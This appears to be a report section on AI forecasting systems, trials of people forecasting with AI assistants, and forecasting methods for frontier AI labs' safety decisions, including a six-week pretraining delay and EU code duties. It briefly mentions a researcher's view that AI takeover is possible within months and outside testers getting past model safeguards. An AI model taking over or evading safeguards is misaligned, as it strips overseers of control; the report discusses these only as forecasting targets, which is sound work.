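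## AI systems as forecasting aids

An organisation can use an AI system to make forecasts, or give its staff an AI assistant, instead of training them. By 2026 the best systems were about as accurate as professional forecasters on public questions that settle within a few months. It is much less clear that an assistant makes ordinary people that accurate.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters consist of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and a program that runs the model several times and combines the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater. Such a system could be asked, for example, whether a grid operator will connect a bus depot within 18 months.

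Several copies of the model search the news separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has found. Each copy then turns its findings into a probability. In a typical prompt for this step, Metaculus tells its own bots to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about. A copy might also look up a base rate, such as the share of past depots connected within 18 months. If five copies answer 62%, 66%, 70%, 74% and 28%, their average is 60%.

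Single runs are unstable because a copy can miss a key fact or use the wrong base rate. Alur and colleagues found that a simple average of several runs was hard to beat. When another copy read all the forecasts and tried to produce a better one, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. Accuracy improved when that copy instead looked for disagreements and ran new searches to settle them. In this example, it might find that the 28% came from an old report that work on the substation had stopped, and raise the forecast to 68%.

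The last step is a statistical correction. If p is the forecast and q the corrected version, then

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

where a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and b moves them all up or down. With a = 2 and b = 0, 68% becomes 82%. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge, for example by saying 60% when the chance is about 85%. Newer models err in different directions. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgment, GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave events higher probabilities than the record justified, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave lower ones. An organisation therefore has to set a and b separately for each model it uses.

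Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people whose bots had won prizes in recent contests. The winners stressed the quality of the research, and often added complexity that didn't help. One of the best bots found out how many cities a service covered by taking a picture of a website's map and counting the dots. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that prize-winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. It also estimates that a good program around the model helps about as much as nine months of progress in the model.

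### Forecasting advice as a prompt

An hour's lesson helps people forecast, so the same advice might help a model. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2025) tested 37 pieces of advice on four models. The models answered 100 questions that were resolved in December 2024, after their training data ended. The table shows how some of the advice changed the Brier score compared with simply asking for a probability. Negative numbers are improvements.

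| Advice in the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of how often similar events happen | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Do a premortem | −0.008 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the two harmful effects were too large to attribute to chance. Longer prompts combining several pieces of advice didn't reliably help. The gains from base rates might still be real, since the Good Judgment Project's lesson improved people's scores by only about 0.02. But that lesson worked mostly by making forecasts less extreme and less noisy, and these models' forecasts were already close to 50%. The two harmful prompts moved their forecasts further from 50%. The models couldn't search for news and are now old, although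 Metaculus also finds that prompts alone can't make up for a weaker model.

### Contests with skilled people

ForecastBench, a public ranking of human and AI forecasters, uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated from templates, such as whether an interest rate will be higher on a later date. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

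The institute compared new AI forecasts with human forecasts from 2024, a weakness Good Judgment had already criticised. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a data lookup. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

Metaculus's contests are a fairer comparison because ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On the contests' logarithmic score, a one-point lead means giving about 1% more probability to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' combined forecasts beat those of the ten best bots by 20 points per question, roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 61% chance and a 50% chance. In spring 2026,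 the lead was 1.25 points over 99 questions.

The lead in the summer contest was only 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. Individual professionals still did better than most individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in spring.

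These results don't show that the two sides are exactly equal, because the margin of error in spring ranged from a lead of nearly 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 points for the bots. The questions also covered many subjects and settled within months, so the results don't show how either side would do on five-year technology forecasts.

In *rTaste*, which is closer to forecasting research, AI agents designed experiments and estimated the probability of a stated result. They scored 0.192, where lower is better, compared with 0.240 for a base rate from the other experiments. The average forecast of six models that read only a short description of each experiment scored 0.179. Searching didn't measurably help the agents, perhaps because there was no news about experiments that hadn't been run.

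### The price on the screen

ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions, so they can score well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how copying would score on the benchmark's scale, the Brier Index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
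| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median did better than the market, but neither result was significant after correcting for the 527 tests. The test is slightly too harsh because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price displayed. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public ranking did no better than copying it.

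Most of the systems' apparent skill on these questions could therefore come from the market, and few organisations have a market for their own questions. This doesn't refute the finding of parity, since the superforecasters saw the price too. The best systems probably do add some information beyond the market price. Alur and colleagues' forecaster was slightly less accurate than market prices on 1,610 hard questions, but averaging its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than the prices alone.

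### People with an AI assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues report the first large trial of people forecasting with a modern chatbot. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of AI papers that would appear on a research site in December. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. Two used GPT-4 Turbo, one instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third was an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

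People with either of the two stronger assistants, one good and one deliberately bad, made 24–28% smaller errors than people with the weak one. The bad assistant helped about as much as the good one, but when one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network was excluded, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

The trial gets a grade of A, but it doesn't show why the assistants helped. Participants could type in any number, and some guesses were wildly wrong. An assistant may have helped mostly by telling people roughly how large the answer should be, much as students who discussed distances between capitals learned their scale. If so, the gain would be smaller on yes-or-no questions, where errors can't be as large. Because the control group also had a chatbot, the trial measured the benefit of a better assistant rather than the benefit of having one.

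The researchers expected weaker forecasters to gain most, but found no consistent evidence of this. Their measure of skill came from a few short questions, so they could have missed a difference.

A small pilot suggests that how people use an AI assistant matters a lot. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had teams of three discuss questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with or without an AI model, and then forecast individually. Ming afterwards sorted the AI users into three styles. Lower scores mean better forecasts.

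| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The AI models alone | | 0.055 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, slightly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. The nine who did best were more curious, more aware that they might be wrong and better at seeing other people's points of view. General ability predicted accuracy among people without AI, but not among those with it.

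The differences between styles are grade D evidence, because people chose their own style and may have differed in other ways. Ming calls the results preliminary and plans a larger study that will assign styles where possible and standardize when people forecast relative to the market. In a separate group of 30, the model asked questions and refused to give answers. Participants disliked this, and those who would otherwise have copied the model's answers did no better than people without AI.

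An organisation that wants to test its own assistant could borrow the design of *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026). Small groups forecast baseball games, and for each game a random half of the groups had an AI agent in their discussion. The researchers reshuffled the groups between sets of questions. Both steps were meant to keep easy games and unusually good groups from favouring one side.

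### Whether errors become more alike

Averaging forecasts works best when people make different mistakes, and colleagues who consult the same AI may start making the same ones. If N forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the expected Brier score of their average forecast is r + (1 − r)/N times an individual's. For ten people with a correlation of 0.2, the average's score is 72% lower than an individual's. If an AI assistant raises the correlation to 0.7, the average's score is only 27% lower. The assistant could therefore improve every individual's forecast and still make the combined forecast worse.

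The 2024 trial found no consistent sign of this, but *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate. Asking several AI models may not restore the variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with what Spiro says is the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some overlap is unavoidable, because any two forecasters who sensibly say 50% about a coin toss will make identical errors.

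Spiro also tested whether AI had influenced Metaculus's human forecasters after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch, their forecasts moved towards the AI models' forecasts no more than new information would explain. The study had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so this is weak evidence that AI had no influence.

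In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts improved when three different models reviewed each other's work, but not when the three were copies of one model. Including weaker forecasters made a team less accurate in Metaculus's summer contest, where a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, compared with 0.26 for a team of the best ten. To keep its forecasters' errors varied, an organisation can have everyone write down a probability before they consult the AI, and record both numbers.

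### An hour of training or an AI assistant

No known trial has directly compared forecasting training with AI assistance. The Good Judgment Project's lesson reduced Brier scores by up to about a tenth. The AI assistants in the 2024 trial reduced errors by about a quarter, but that trial used numerical questions and a different measure. In Ming's pilot, the models alone scored 0.09 better than people without AI, more than four times the lesson's gain. The comparison is rough, but for public questions that settle soon, a good AI system probably improves accuracy more than an hour of training does.

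Forecasting training and AI assistance are both inexpensive. Training 30 analysts takes 30 hours of staff time, and the benefit lasted at least the forecasting year. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues reported that a model cost less than a cent per thousand tokens (a token is slightly shorter than a word). At that price, ten runs of 50,000 tokens each would cost less than $5. Building a competitive system costs more, and Dhawka and colleagues report that it takes hours to months. An assistant is a procedure, so most of its benefit probably disappears when people stop using it, although novices in one experiment stayed better calibrated after seeing a cautious model's predictions.

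People still have to choose the questions. In the Metaculus contests, human experts write each question and the exact rules for settling it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) points out that a single probability is little help to decision makers, who also need to know why something is likely and what would change that. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, expects AI to be good at supplying those answers too. But if a manager asks whether a supplier will go bankrupt when the real danger is a late delivery, even an accurate forecast won't address that danger.

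Training may also help people judge an AI's reasons. According to de Neufville, AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, are too sure of their reasoning or can't open a web page that a person could read. Someone who understands base rates can ask which past cases a forecast relies on and whether they are relevant. These checks matter most for technology forecasts, since Metaculus prompts its bots to put extra weight on the status quo, a habit that may have misled superforecasters about AI in 2022. Nobody has tested whether trained people are better at spotting an AI's mistakes.

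People are hardest to replace on secret or novel questions. An AI forecaster gets much of its accuracy from searching public sources, so it will miss a fact that exists only in classified files or a company's private negotiations. Security rules may also forbid staff from entering such facts into an outside service. Novel questions may have no market price or obvious base rate. Without a market price, ForecastBench's own test models did barely better than answering 50% every time. Those models lacked the search tools of the best systems, and the agents in *rTaste* beat a base rate on new experiments, so AI can still be useful on novel questions. But an organisation has less reason to trust AI on such questions, and should score the AI's forecasts alongside its analysts' before relying on either.

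## What suits teams making decisions about frontier AI

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, have to judge when a model will be able to do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. They also have to judge whether their safeguards will be ready by then and, if not, what a delay would gain. Regulators face the same questions. No known experiment has tested a forecasting method on people who make these decisions, so the evidence for every method is indirect.

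### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions) and to protect its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

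A day later, Lifland (2026) published an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The other estimates in the table are Lifland's.

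| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for the two middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The two sets of figures look consistent, but they don't confirm each other, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions, and the 60–90 day estimates assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

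Nobody can score these estimates, because nobody will see what would have happened without the delay. One assumption behind them is testable, though. Gould and Bostock say the waiting period has a limited effect because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A company could randomly assign research tasks to the two models and time the work, much as Becker and colleagues did with programmers working with and without AI.

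The two-to-three-day figure also leaves out what Anthropic said it wanted the time for. Suppose 5 of a company's last 12 security projects finished on time and 10 finished no more than six weeks late. Going by that record, delaying training by six weeks raises the chance that the next project is ready in time from 42% to 83%. That could be a very good reason to wait, even if waiting barely delays dangerous capabilities.

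A delay helps only if the company uses the time. In September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies temporarily changing their pace still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. A company could answer both doubts by publishing, before a delay begins, a list of the security changes it plans and the probability that each will be finished by the end.

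People also disagree about how much time would be enough. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had written about the benefits of gaining "even an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years and probably an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Better forecasts of test scores wouldn't settle this dispute, which is largely about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe.

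### What the rules already require

Companies that provide the most advanced models in the European Union can meet some of their legal duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Its chapter on serious risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes several forecasting duties. Each company defines risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The company has to justify this estimate, which may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

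A company can learn almost nothing from a forecast such as "between 2027 and 2029", because the range doesn't show how sure the company is. A probability distribution can be scored. Suppose a company gives a 10% chance of reaching the tier by the end of March, 30% by the end of June and 60% by the end of December, and reaches it in May. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.16, for an average of 0.22. Because all three forecasts depend on the same event, they provide little more evidence of the forecaster's skill than a single forecast would.

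The company must also gather information that doesn't come from testing its own model. The code suggests forecasting trends in computing power and algorithms, and interviewing experts or convening panels, but doesn't require any particular method. The company has to write scenarios for each risk and estimate the probability and severity of harm, though a label such as "moderate" is enough.

Under the code, companies may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin, and the margin has to allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is the strongest reason in the code to score past forecasts. A company that finds its 90% ranges contained the true value only half the time should use a bigger margin.

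Many companies also publish their own safety frameworks, which set out the tests and protections they plan to use as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than double the number at the start of that year. METR (2025) has published an example framework, based mainly on the EU code and partly on a Californian law. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices, so a framework that mentions forecasting doesn't show that anyone uses the forecasts.

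### Matching methods to judgments

| Judgment | Method | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Will any model reach a given test score by 31 March? | Practice with scored probabilities, then averaging | Tested on world politics, inferred for AI |
| When will a model have a dangerous capability, if specialists disagree? | Separate written estimates, an exchange of reasons, then new estimates and their median | Averaging tested on real events, the exchange mostly on quizzes; inferred for AI |
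| Will a safeguard be ready in time? | Start from how often similar projects finished on time | Inferred: forecasters who used past cases did better, but nobody tested that step alone |
| Should the company take a step it can't undo? | A premortem, or a sincere dissenter who speaks first | Tested on confidence and on groups' choices, inferred for accuracy |
| What could the company do? | Scenarios | Inferred: workshops changed experts' preferences, but without a control group |
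| How would a rival or a government respond? | Role-play, repeated several times | Inferred: accurate on eight conflicts, but without random assignment |

Scored practice suits recurring questions, and companies have plenty of these. For example, before each round of safety testing, staff could estimate the probability that outside testers will get past a new safeguard within 40 hours. They would learn the result within days, and they would be practicing on their own subject. Any accompanying lesson should cover extending trends as well as counting past cases.

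Specialists disagree most about the larger questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as thinking an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as expecting superintelligence by 2030, while many others are sceptical of short timelines. A median of such different views hides why they differ. It is more useful to ask each person what they expect in the next three months that the others don't. If one expects AI to halve the time a standard research task takes and another expects no change, the result will be modest evidence about whose longer forecast to trust.

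Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, since anyone may copy them. Suppose ten people each write down the chance that outsiders will remove the safeguards within 30 days. Nine say 10–20%, and one says 70%. The person who said 70% speaks first, the group holds a premortem, and everyone then writes down a second estimate. The decision makers should see both sets of estimates, since a premortem can push them too high. If the second set is much higher but nobody has raised a new fact, the first is probably more accurate.

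Scenarios are better for finding options than for judging probabilities. A related method, robust decision making, uses a computer model to test plans against many possible futures. fp21 describes an early study of climate policy that combined 30 uncertain inputs into 1,611 futures. A carbon tax helped in all of them, while a subsidy for clean technology was worthwhile except where climate damage was small and the technology spread easily, so the planners needed probabilities only for those two inputs. A company could test a plan to delay training in the same way. If the plan fails only when a rival is less than two months behind, the company's forecasters can concentrate on estimating how far behind the rival is.

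### Incentives, secrecy and leaders who ignore forecasts

A forecast that a dangerous capability is near can cost a company a lot of money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, but after a security breach. Anthropic's delay did not follow a breach, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's price is very weak evidence that investors reward caution.

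People whose bonuses depend on a launch may sincerely judge the danger to be distant, and people who want a slowdown may judge it to be close. Scoring their forecasts is a check on both groups. According to fp21, forecasters do better when they know they will be judged on accuracy rather than on how they reached the forecast. fp21 also reports that teams lose their advantage when they start from an overly optimistic figure, and that cautious members worry about being the group's pessimist. So a meeting about whether a safeguard will be ready shouldn't open with the planned launch date.

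Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company advance its own models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. EU officials told companies in July that such clauses were only for exceptional cases, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A company that wants to act because it expects a rival to release an unsafe model is making a forecast, and should have to give a probability and a date. If only half of the releases it called 80% likely happen, regulators have good reason to doubt its next forecast.

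Secrecy makes it hard to compare companies. The EU taskforce has considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. But each company defines its own risk tiers, so "tier 3 by June" may mean different things at two companies. Companies would need to forecast a shared public milestone, such as the length of software task that a model can complete. A trusted outsider could then collect the forecasts and publish only the median. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, who could also keep sealed forecasts and score them later.

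The most serious events are also too rare for a company to score its forecasts of them. It would have to watch roughly 1,000 comparable releases to tell a 1% chance of disaster from a 2% chance with reasonable confidence. It can forecast near misses, which are more frequent, but these may have different causes. An accurate method can also become less accurate over time. fp21 describes a CIA-sponsored model that identified 86% of cases of political instability between 1995 and 2004 but only 35% over the following decade. AI is changing faster than world politics, so teams should check every year that their methods are still accurate.

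Accurate forecasts are useless if leaders ignore them, and fp21 says policymakers often do. In one experiment, people with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore an algorithm's advice, and were less accurate as a result. The people who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter worried that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of tracking frontier AI and working out what it meant for the office. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by technical experts.

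A company can make its forecasts harder to ignore by agreeing beforehand which probability will trigger which action. If starting security work early costs $5 million, and being caught without it would cost $50 million, starting early is worthwhile once the chance of needing it exceeds 5/50, or 10%. Someone who dislikes the trigger may keep the forecast at 9%, so the forecasters shouldn't report to the people who would bear the cost. When leaders overrule a forecast, they should write down their own probability so the company can later compare the two.

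### A trial that a company could run

The probability lesson is the easiest method to test. The company would randomly assign half of the participants to take the lesson and the other half to read something equally long about forecasting that contains no tips. Everyone would then answer the same questions by the same deadline, before talking to colleagues or consulting an AI assistant. The questions should be about events outside the company's control whose outcomes will be known within three months. The analysis should include everyone who was assigned to a group, even those who skipped the lesson.

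The number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/g)²

where g is the gap between the groups' average scores and s is the spread (the standard deviation) of individuals' scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In the first year of the Good Judgment Project's tournament, the gap was 0.12 on the standardised scale and the spread about 0.26, which gives about 75 people per group. In the fourth year the gap was 0.07 and the spread 0.25, which gives 200. A company should plan for the smaller gap, since its staff may be less keen than the project's volunteers.

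More questions reduce the spread because luck on individual questions averages out. The table assumes that the tournament's forecasters answered about 60 unrelated questions each.

| Questions per person | People per group for a gap of 0.12 | People per group for a gap of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 450 |
| 20 | 110 | 300 |
| 60 | 75 | 200 |
| 150 | 65 | 170 |

Using more than 60 questions helps little, because on this assumption about three quarters of the variance comes from lasting differences between people. The questions also need to be varied. If 20 questions all concern progress on similar tests, and the luck on any two is correlated at 0.2, they provide only about as much information as four unrelated questions. Scoring everyone on a first set of questions before the lottery helps more. If those scores are correlated at 0.6 with later ones, adjusting for them cuts the number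 of people needed by 36%, from 200 per group to about 130.

Few companies have that many suitable staff. With 40 people, 20 in each group, a company would have about a 30% chance of detecting the larger gap and a 14% chance of detecting the smaller one. The observed gap would have to be at least 0.16 to be statistically significant, so a trial of this size that found a significant benefit would almost certainly exaggerate it. A trial that found no significant gap would be very weak evidence that the training doesn't work.

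Pooling participants from several companies solves much of this. Ten companies with 40 participants each would supply 200 per group, and seven companies would be enough with the adjustment for earlier scores. Recruiting that many would be hard, since the drafters of the EU chapter expected its rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but government staff could take part too. Each company should randomly assign its own participants to the two groups, so that differences between companies don't affect the comparison. To protect secrets, the companies could use public questions and share only scores.

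Trained people may pass on what they have learned to colleagues in the control group, which would make the lesson look less useful. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other prevents this but requires more people, because teammates tend to have similar scores. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' scores, the number needed per group rises from 200 to 280. Each person would spend six hours on the trial, five answering sixty questions at five minutes each and one on the lesson or reading, so a trial with 400 people would use about 2,400 hours of staff time.

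Testing whether an expert panel forecasts better after its members exchange reasons takes far fewer people, since the same experts can forecast each question before and after the exchange. The limit is the number of questions. Suppose the exchange improves the Brier score of the panel's median by 0.02 on average, and the improvement varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10. The company would need about 200 settled questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which would take around ten months at 60 questions a quarter.
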